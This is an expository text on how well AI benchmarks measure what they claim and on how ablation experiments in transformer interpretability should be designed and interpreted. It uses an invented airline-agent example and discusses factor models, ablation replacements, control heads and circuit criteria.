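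Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. The airline could ask experienced staff to rate several agents on recorded conversations, then check whether their ranking roughly matches the benchmark's. Two tests on the same topic don't always agree. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that some model rankings diverged widely, and a few reversed, on items that closely matched the original benchmark's topic.

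A measure also needs discriminant validity, which means its results should differ from those of tests that measure other things. If the airline's benchmark ranked agents in exactly the same order as a programming test, the managers would find it hard to justify calling it a measure of customer service.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as which agent will leave the fewest passengers stranded next month.

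Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked convergence and discrimination by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped under labels such as "reasoning", "knowledge", "bias" and "refusal". They dropped eight benchmarks because the scores hardly separated the models or answer formatting had distorted the rankings. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two rankings of models matched, on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

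The capability benchmarks showed convergent but not discriminant validity. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but so did a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Of the four capability labels, only summarization was distinct from the others.

Many safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Within refusal, bias and safety detection, correlations between benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model ranks well on one bias benchmark even though it would rank badly on another. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. Bias may be several different things, and two benchmarks that each measure one of them properly needn't agree. In that case, "bias" is too broad a term for what either score measures.

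Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format sometimes mattered more than its subject. When they tried to predict which benchmarks would agree, a shared answer format had about twice the weight of a shared label (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, a shared label no longer helped predict agreement. Two "refusal" benchmarks may therefore agree partly because they use the same kind of grader.

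They also tested whether individual benchmarks measure what they are said to measure. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

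Benchmark labels can pass these tests. A model that declined every request would get a perfect score on a typical refusal benchmark, so researchers created over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise models for declining harmless requests. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the predictions by 0.062 for a refusal and an over-refusal benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

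### When every benchmark correlates with every other

One way to make these checks more precise is to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried this in an Oxford master's thesis, which came out as a paper in February 2026. (Kearns is also the second author of the review of 445 benchmarks.)

His starting point is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to study human abilities:

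x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, called factors. The matrix L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The last term, e, is error specific to each benchmark, such as the effect of confusing instructions. Statistical software estimates the loadings from the scores of many models. Two benchmarks that measure mathematics should have high loadings on the same factor, and a history quiz should have a lower loading on it.

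Kearns suspected that this model would mistake size for ability. Language models tend to improve at almost everything as they grow, so a factor that looks like general intelligence might largely reflect the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each ability depend partly on size:

f = w log(n) + ε

where n is the number of parameters, w states how much each ability grows with size, and ε is whatever size leaves unexplained. He also transformed the scores, because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow.

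Kearns fitted both models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The data cover 4,395 models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between two groups of tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size could predict.

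The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as simple listing and parsing, commonsense reasoning, and keeping track of several steps. He concludes that size created the illusion of a single dominant factor.

His own results make that explanation doubtful. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped transformation but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, with little contribution from the size term. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original factor, so that factor may reflect something else as well.

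The evidence that the new model predicts better is also weak. Kearns hid each group of tasks in turn, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how the estimated abilities related to scores on that group, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model and 1.473 for an established method based on principal components, which summarise many scores in a few numbers. His model did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but he reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). Comparing the two methods group by group gives a p-value of about 0.18, also not significant. About 70% of the gap in average error comes from a single group of tasks.

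The general correlation holds despite these doubts. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an even stronger one among leading commercial and open models, with an average of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks. Developers rarely publish the size of such models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The main factor tracked the release date, which explained about half of its variation.

Suppose models' scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as well with their scores on geography trivia as with their scores on another mathematics benchmark. A model may still be excellent at mathematics, but Kearns argues that the scores then give no reason to speak of a mathematical ability rather than a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

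Correlated scores don't show that there is only one ability, either. Among children aged five to fifteen, height correlates with vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, which are all different things, because they all increase with age. Newer and larger language models likewise tend to be better at many things, so separate abilities could improve together. To tell whether there is one ability or several, researchers need models of similar size and age that differ in other ways, such as one trained mainly on code. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for general ability, so their failure to separate reasoning from knowledge could mean either that the two are one ability or that they are separate abilities that improve together.

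### Ranking without naming an ability

Perhaps none of this matters to someone who only wants to choose the better model. A benchmark that reliably ranks better models higher could be useful even if nobody can say what it measures, just as thermometers were useful before anyone had a good theory of heat.

Hardt (2025) gives the best evidence for this view in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In image recognition, models' rankings on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, carried over well to many other datasets. Researchers built one dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data so that it resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. Accuracies didn't carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

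That experiment compared designs trained on the same data, so its result may not apply to language-model benchmarks, which compare finished models whose developers chose different data and may have prepared for the test. Zhu's study is closer to the language-model case. Four of its twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. Across 96 model configurations, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead of the average explained 81%, but the average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

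The economic benchmarks were highly predictable, but they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, so there was no sign of a distinct "economic ability". A defender of rankings would expect this result. However, the eleven predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three, and all twelve benchmarks came from one leaderboard. Zhu showed that benchmarks predict one another and says that whether they predict how well a model does someone's job is a separate question.

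A defence based on prediction thus needs an outcome from outside the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term "criterion validity" for a score's relation to such an outcome, and warns that cleaning up a dataset doesn't establish it. It also calls for incremental validity, meaning that the score adds information beyond general indicators of capability. This standard is hard to meet because the general indicators are already informative. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in Zhu's economic benchmarks.

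Suppose the airline had tried out twenty agents on real passengers (the figures are again invented). Its benchmark correlates 0.70 with the share of passengers rebooked correctly. A public index of general capability correlates 0.75 with the same outcome and 0.90 with the benchmark. The index alone explains 56.3% of the variance between agents, and the index and the benchmark together explain 56.6%. The benchmark does predict the outcome, but it adds so little to the index that the airline could have predicted almost as well without writing its 500 tasks.

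The prediction also has to hold among the agents the airline would seriously consider. A correlation across very different systems comes largely from the gap between the best and the worst. If the finalists' benchmark scores spread only a quarter as widely as those of all twenty agents, and the relationship is otherwise unchanged, the correlation falls from 0.70 to about 0.24, and the airline would learn little from the scores about which finalist to pick. It should also expect predictions to be worse for new models that are stronger than any it has tried. All three methods Kearns tested were less accurate on the strongest fifth of models than on the rest.

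Even a benchmark that passes these tests can lose its value once developers compete on it, because they may find ways to raise the score without improving anything else. Someone has to keep checking whether the score still predicts new outcomes.

*EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark can help detect the effect of a meaningful change even when it is unsuitable as a measure of a broad ability. If the airline rewrites its agent's instructions and wants to know whether it has broken anything, it needs a benchmark that reliably detects such damage, but that benchmark doesn't have to measure customer service ability in general.

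But a ranking can't show that any of the models is good enough. The best of ten agents may still strand too many passengers, and according to Hardt, scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. Some decisions also depend on whether a model has a particular ability. Kearns points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators may assess these capabilities with benchmarks, but to apply the article they have to say which capability a score measures and what level of it makes a model a systemic risk.

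## Ablation: how parts of a network are disabled and the effect measured

In the invented airline example, the researcher testing whether one attention head helps copy booking references must decide where in the network to intervene, what to replace the head's output with, and what to compare the result with. A mistake in any of these choices can produce a large effect that has little to do with the head, or hide an effect the head does have.

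### The parts of a transformer

The agent's model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which its layers then update in turn. Each layer adds its result to what is already there, so after layer ℓ the list for a token is

h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

where h₀ represents the token itself, and a and m are what the attention heads and the MLP block of each layer have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information through it. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the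 scores into probabilities.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of information from their streams to the current token's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately, transforming what is already in that token's stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, MLP blocks often retrieve facts. If a passenger mentions Lisbon, a head could carry the word to the place where the model is writing its search command, and an MLP block could supply the airport code.

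Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one and let the rest of the network run as usual. Removing a module of the surrounding software, as the acoustics study did with parts of its agent, is also called ablation but is a different experiment. If the airline deletes the code that supplies the agent with earlier messages, the model still receives ordinary text, and the airline could use the resulting agent. When a researcher disables a head, however, the later layers may receive combinations of numbers that never occurred in training.

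### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

effect = log p(correct answer, head intact) − log p(correct answer, head disabled)

The researcher averages this over many prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a positive effect means the ablation did harm. Suppose the model gives the next token of the booking reference a probability of 0.90 with the head and 0.60 without it (these figures are also invented). The effect is log(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41 nats. For an answer of several tokens, she adds the tokens' log-probabilities.

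In this example the correct token is still the most likely one at 0.60, so the model would write the same command and accuracy would not change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that accuracy misses large changes that don't cross a threshold and exaggerates small ones that do. Raw probability has a similar weakness because it responds much more strongly to changes in the logits near a threshold than elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares probability with the difference between two answers' logits and reports that the choice of measure changed which tokens seemed to matter when a model recalled a fact.

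### What to put in the head's place

To disable an attention head, researchers have to replace its output with something else, because a computer can't simply leave the head out of the calculation. Each replacement gives a different comparison.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What the intact model is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | A model in which the head adds nothing |
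| Mean | The head's average output over a reference set of prompts | A model in which the head adds the same typical output every time |
| Resample | The head's output on another prompt, drawn at random | A model in which the head responds to the wrong prompt |
| Optimal | The single constant that does the least damage | The best the rest of the model can do without this head's information |

Replacing a component's output with zero can remove more than the information it carries about the prompt. Suppose one number in a head's output is always between 4.8 and 5.2, whatever the prompt, and the later layers have learned to work with a value near 5. Mean ablation removes only the variation of 0.2 either way. Zero ablation also removes the 5, which may disrupt layers that never used the variation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*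 (2024) gives this as the reason why zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones further up. In its experiments, the researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance when they used zero ablation.

The information that mean ablation removes depends on which messages are averaged. If the airline's researcher averages over messages that all contain a booking reference, the average may still give the later layers the information that a reference is coming, and she will have removed only the information about which one. Resampling uses values that the head produces on real messages, but those values can add wrong information. If they come from another passenger's message, they may contain that passenger's reference, and the model may copy it. The probability of the correct reference then falls partly because the model has received a wrong one.

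Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm done by ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, which is the insertion of information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training. To measure deletion alone, they search for the constant replacement that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the intact model's. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each at least as harmful as the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

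Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that harms performance least. The test used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect and 17.7% of the resampling effect. So most of the effect of a typical zero ablation on this task was harm done by the zeros themselves. Optimal ablation doesn't remove this kind of problem entirely, since any constant may still pass misleading information to later layers, and the researcher has to find a new constant for each component and task.

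The choice of replacement matters less for some heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, while disabling five random heads lowered it by about 6%. A gentler replacement isn't always more informative. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 for both groups of heads being compared, so it didn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore used zeros, and they treat a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads in the sense that performance falls when they are removed completely.

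### A hook in the wrong place

Researchers disable an attention head with a hook, a short piece of code that runs at a chosen point in the network and can overwrite the values there. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found a misplaced hook while auditing an existing program.

Suppose a layer has two heads, with results r₁ and r₂. The program places the results side by side, multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the product to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that this multiplication is the same as computing W₁r₁ + W₂r₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the parts of the matrix that belong to each head. If the hook sets r₁ to zero before the multiplication, W₁r₁ disappears and W₂r₂ stays the same. If it zeroes the first half of the numbers after the multiplication, both heads lose part of their contribution and neither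 is disabled. The program that Huang audited did this. The mistake is easy to make because the hook runs without an error message and the model's output does change.

Huang compared the two placements on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the copying task, the model read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to continue with the fourth. The effects of the 144 heads under the faulty placement barely correlated with their effects under the correct one (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Two random lists would also have no head in common about 84% of the time, so the faulty placement was little better than chance at finding important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap.

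### Floors, ceilings and control heads

GPT-2 small picked the right word in 99.5% of the 200 copying examples, but the average log-probability of that word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Disabling part of the model could lower that probability a lot and still leave the word ranked first, so accuracy near 100% can hide a considerable effect. Huang also gave the model 200 sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, and it got none of them right. Disabling parts of the model could therefore still lower the log-probability, which was −7.44 nats, but not the accuracy.

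Huang then used half of the copying examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to measure those effects again. The split matters because the top five of 144 noisy measurements will tend to include some that were high by luck. The effects persisted in the second half, where disabling one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), reducing its probability by about a third. Huang disabled the heads one at a time, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of disabling all five together.

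Disabling any heads may do some harm, so the 0.412 nats should be compared with the effect of disabling random ones. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and none reached 0.412. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets that matched the selected set's number of heads in each layer but left out the selected heads. Their average was 0.051 nats, and none came close to 0.412. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also matches its random heads by layer, because the heads it studies are concentrated in late layers.

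These heads matter more for copying than their neighbours do, but they might matter for every other task too. Huang subtracted each head's effect on the sums from its effect on copying and got an average difference of 0.139 nats, so about two-thirds of the effect on copying also appeared in arithmetic. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger rerun, with 500 examples per task. In that rerun, the five heads still mattered more than both kinds of control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.001), so the heads passed the specificity test in that model but not in the other.

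Arithmetic was also a poor choice of comparison. GPT-2 small can't add, so a lower log-probability for the right sum doesn't show that the model got worse at adding. It may only show that the model got worse at predicting a number. A task the model can do would have been a better test.

Huang tested two related models, both tiny by current standards, on two artificial tasks, using one split of the examples and only zero ablation. The study can't show how often published results contain the same errors. But the argument that the hook is faulty rests on matrix algebra rather than on the sample, so it applies to any transformer that mixes its heads in this way. The controls also need little compute. The main analysis took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor, because Huang could draw all the control sets from effects already measured.

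Those controls match the number of heads and their layers, but not the size of the heads' outputs. Zeroing a head that adds large numbers to the residual stream disturbs the network more than zeroing one that adds small numbers, and it may do more harm for that reason alone.

### Disturbances of the same size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, dealt with this problem in an image classifier. MambaVision passes information between parts of a picture using attention mixers and mixers based on Mamba, a newer alternative to attention. The obvious way to learn what each kind does is to replace each mixer's output with its mean and measure how much accuracy falls.

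Replacing an output x with its mean x̄ is the same as adding x̄ − x to the residual stream. For each mixer, Kousar and Zia also added these same numbers in a shuffled order. The shuffled disturbance is exactly as large and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the mixer computed, so any extra damage from the real ablation depends on the content of the output. They ran both ablations on three sizes of the model, using all 50,000 images of a standard test set and ten shuffles per mixer. The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has 12 mixers and classifies 82.19% of the images correctly.

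| Disabled in MambaVision-T | Accuracy lost, real ablation (points) | Accuracy lost, shuffled disturbance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mixer L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Attention mixer L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| All six Mamba mixers | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention mixers | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Shuffled numbers do at least as much damage at L2B4 as the real ones. An ordinary ablation study would rank L2B4 as the most important mixer in the model, but that rank shows that the network is fragile at that point and is weak evidence about what the mixer computes. Of the 12 mixers, only L3B3 did significantly more damage than its shuffled version after correcting for the 12 tests. Averaged over all 12, the real and shuffled losses differed by 0.016 points, and the 90% interval was well inside the margin of 0.10 that Kousar and Zia had set before the main runs.

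A test that never finds an effect would give the same result, so they also ran it on two image classifiers without Mamba, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. It found significant differences in seven of DeiT-Small's 12 layers and eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks, though some were reversed, with the shuffled version doing more damage. Ablating a single MambaVision mixer does so little damage that the absolute differences could hardly have been large. Relative to the damage, the content effect on accuracy was 0.20 in MambaVision-T, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91. The results therefore do not show that MambaVision's mixers compute nothing in particular.

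Disabling several attention mixers at once shows the effect of what they compute. Disabling all six did about seven times the combined damage of disabling each one separately. The damage compounded much less when Kousar and Zia shuffled the mixers instead, even when they shuffled neighbouring mixers in the same way so that the disturbances could reinforce one another. This effect appeared in all three sizes of the model. But of the four strongest pairs, only one did significantly more damage when disabled than when shuffled.

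Language models show the same pattern. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), disabling four attention heads together cut a small model's accuracy from 84% to 15%, but disabling any one of them alone left it at 59% or higher. Disabling four other heads in the same layer did not change accuracy. A small effect from disabling one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing.

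The MambaVision results also complicate the advice to use log-probability. Disabling L3B3 lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct class. The model was underconfident after training, and some ablations raised its confidence, including when it was wrong. Kousar and Zia therefore also recorded the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes, which doesn't change when only the model's overall confidence does. By that measure, real and shuffled ablations of single mixers were almost indistinguishable.

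The shuffled control matches the size and place of the real disturbance but not its direction, so if later layers happen to be sensitive to that direction, the experiment will count the sensitivity as a content effect. All the Mamba mixers in a stage also come before all the attention mixers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a mixer's kind from that of its position. One shuffle is not enough, because in the largest model three mixers seemed to have content effects with one shuffle but not with ten.

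### Before crediting the head

The airline's researcher would need the following checks before attributing a drop in correct booking references to the head she disabled.

1. The hook changes this head's values before the output projection and nothing else, and removing the hook restores the original output exactly.
2. The model can do the task, and the measure has room to move in both directions. If log-probability and accuracy disagree, the rank of the correct answer can show whether only the model's confidence has changed.
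3. The effect appears with mean and resample ablation as well as with zeros. She should compute the mean from the kind of messages she is testing. Kousar and Zia found that means from images of the wrong resolution hid a content effect of 0.23 points.
4. The effect appears in messages that she didn't use to choose the head.
5. It is larger than the effect of other heads in the same layer, and larger than that of several shuffled disturbances of the same size.
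6. If she wants to claim that the head serves copying in particular, the effect is larger than on other tasks that the model can do. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a strict version of this test by subtracting the largest damage on any other family of tasks.
7. If the effect is small, she has also disabled the head together with others that might replace it before she calls it unimportant.

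## Ablation: what an effect says about how a model works

If the attention head passes all of these checks and disabling it still lowers the probability of the correct booking reference, the airline's researcher can conclude that the head matters for copying references. But the head may not do the copying itself, because a head that only marked where the reference begins could have produced the same results.

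### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence needed | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The part matters here | Performance on the chosen inputs falls when the researcher disables it | Disabling any other part might do as much harm |
| It matters more than comparable parts | The fall is larger than with matched controls | The model may need the part for every task |
| It matters for this task in particular | The fall is larger than on other tasks that the model can do | The part may supply something the task needs without doing the work itself |
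| It performs a known computation | The researcher correctly predicts how the output changes when she alters what the part receives or sends | A different computation might make the same predictions |

To support the last claim, the researcher has to predict a more specific effect than damage. She can run the model on a message with the reference K7QX2M, but replace the head's output with its output on a message with the reference R4TB9L. If the head copies the reference, the model should write R4TB9L. If the model only gives K7QX2M a lower probability, the head may do something else that copying depends on.

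*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes interchange intervention accuracy, a way to score such swaps. The researcher writes down the algorithm she thinks the network follows, makes corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, and measures how closely their outputs match. Researchers usually test a random sample of inputs because trying every combination is impractical. They have also tested only a few hand-written algorithms of the vast number possible, so even if one matches perfectly, a different algorithm might match equally well.

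### Criteria for a circuit

An attention head rarely does a task alone, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour.

A circuit is necessary if performance collapses when the researcher disables it and leaves the rest of the network intact. It is sufficient if it can still do the task when she disables everything else. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, mistakes included. A circuit that got more sums right than the full model would be sufficient for addition but not very faithful. (Some researchers use "faithful" more loosely, for any explanation that matches how the model really works.)

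A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, even the backups. Suppose two heads can each copy the booking reference, and the researcher's circuit contains only one of them. The circuit alone writes the right reference, so it looks faithful. But if she disables that head in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit stops copying while the full model keeps copying with the other head, which shows that the circuit was incomplete.

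A minimal circuit has no superfluous parts. Testing the parts one at a time can make a useful part look superfluous. If a circuit has two copying heads that can replace each other, disabling either one alone changes nothing. A fairer test is whether removing a part impairs the circuit under at least one condition, such as when the part's backup is already disabled.

### Circuits that recur but are not specific

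A circuit can do well on all of these criteria and still consist of parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five language models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in the prompt, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

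For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the parts that made this list in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples:

necessity = (accuracy with control disabled − accuracy with circuit disabled) / accuracy of the intact model

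The control is a random set of other parts, with the same number of each type. A second formula measures whether the circuit matters for its own task in particular:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on the task when its own circuit is disabled − average accuracy lost on the same task when each other task's circuit is disabled

Suppose a model gets 80% of sums right, 70% with the control disabled and 30% with the addition circuit disabled. The necessity is (70 − 30)/80, or 0.5. Suppose also that disabling each of the other five tasks' circuits leaves 31% of sums right on average. Accuracy then drops by 50 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 49 without one of the others, so the specificity gap is one point. Despite the necessity of 0.5, there is little reason to call it an addition circuit.

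The real results for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) look much like this. Li and Subramani also built circuits from individual neurons, the units inside MLP blocks. There are roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many neurons as components. They used two methods to estimate contributions, EAP-IG and RelP. Both approximate the effect of replacing a part's activation with its value on an altered prompt, since making each replacement separately would be slow.

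| Circuit made of | Method | Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Mostly the same components appear in every example of a task, and for five of the six tasks (all but Boolean logic), disabling them did clearly more harm than disabling the control. But disabling another task's circuit did almost as much harm. With neuron circuits, by contrast, disabling a task's own neurons usually hurts that task far more than disabling another task's neurons does. But few neurons recur from one example to the next, so the circuit hardly describes how the model does the task in general.

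The component circuits are so unspecific because they share most of their parts. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of that model's components. Earlier researchers found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and interpreted this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so the shared parts may simply be ones that every task needs. They also suggest that reusing general-purpose parts may help the models handle new tasks.

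A specificity gap near zero could also arise if disabling any of the circuits left the model unable to do anything, because all of them would then look equally important. Li and Subramani therefore also disabled only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on sums and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks, so the method can detect specific components where they exist. For the other five tasks, disabling these components reduced accuracy elsewhere about as much as on their own task, or more.

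The two methods also produced circuits with different components. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an overlap of 0.23, which means two circuits of 50 components each would share about 19. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so anyone who claims to have found "the" circuit for a task should name the method they used.

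### When disabling a part does nothing

A model may use a head even if disabling it changes nothing, because other layers can compensate. McGrath and colleagues found such compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer and by how much that logit dropped when they disabled the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because disabling a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

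Their examples show two reasons for this. A later attention layer compensated for the ablation, and some later MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation.

MLP blocks can make an ablation understate a part's importance even when the model has no backup for that part. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an early part adds x to the answer's logit, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 10, the two together add 3. Disabling the early part removes its 10, but the later part then no longer subtracts 7, so the logit falls by only 3, less than a third of the early part's direct contribution.

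A null result shows that the network doesn't need the part on those inputs, as long as the experiment was precise enough to detect an effect. To argue that the part is idle, the researcher would also have to show that it contributes nothing directly and that disabling it together with parts that might substitute for it makes no difference.

### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where ablation shows the model stores it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned.

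They located each fact with causal tracing, which works like ablation in reverse. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise in the tokens for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original values in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and treated the layers that brought the answer back as carrying the fact. Next they used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

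Edits to a layer generally worked no better on the facts that tracing found there, which is evidence against the assumption that facts are easiest to change where they are located. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

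Those percentages slightly exaggerate the point. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained much less in those tests, 58.5% on average across all conditions, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. They got similar results when they located facts by setting parts of the model to zero.

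Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries a fact in a normal run, while an editor needs a place where a change will override that fact. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, there may be many such places. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the editor made the change. The airline's researcher should be equally careful, because even if the head does copy references, adjusting it may not be the best way to stop the agent from copying the wrong one.

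### Pathways that the model doesn't normally use

An intervention can even succeed by creating a route that the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers replace only one direction in a part's activations (one weighted combination of its numbers) instead of all the activations.

The paper's smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x. The output is zero times the first unit, plus twice the second, plus the third. An input of 1 gives unit values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second is always zero.

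Now a researcher takes the sum of the first two units from a run on the number 5 and imposes it on a run on the number 1, keeping the difference between the units at 1. Their sum rises from 1 to 5, so they become 3 and 2, and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The network behaves as if it had received a 5 because the researcher has switched on the second unit, which is never active in normal use. If she overlooks this, she might conclude that the first two units carry the input.

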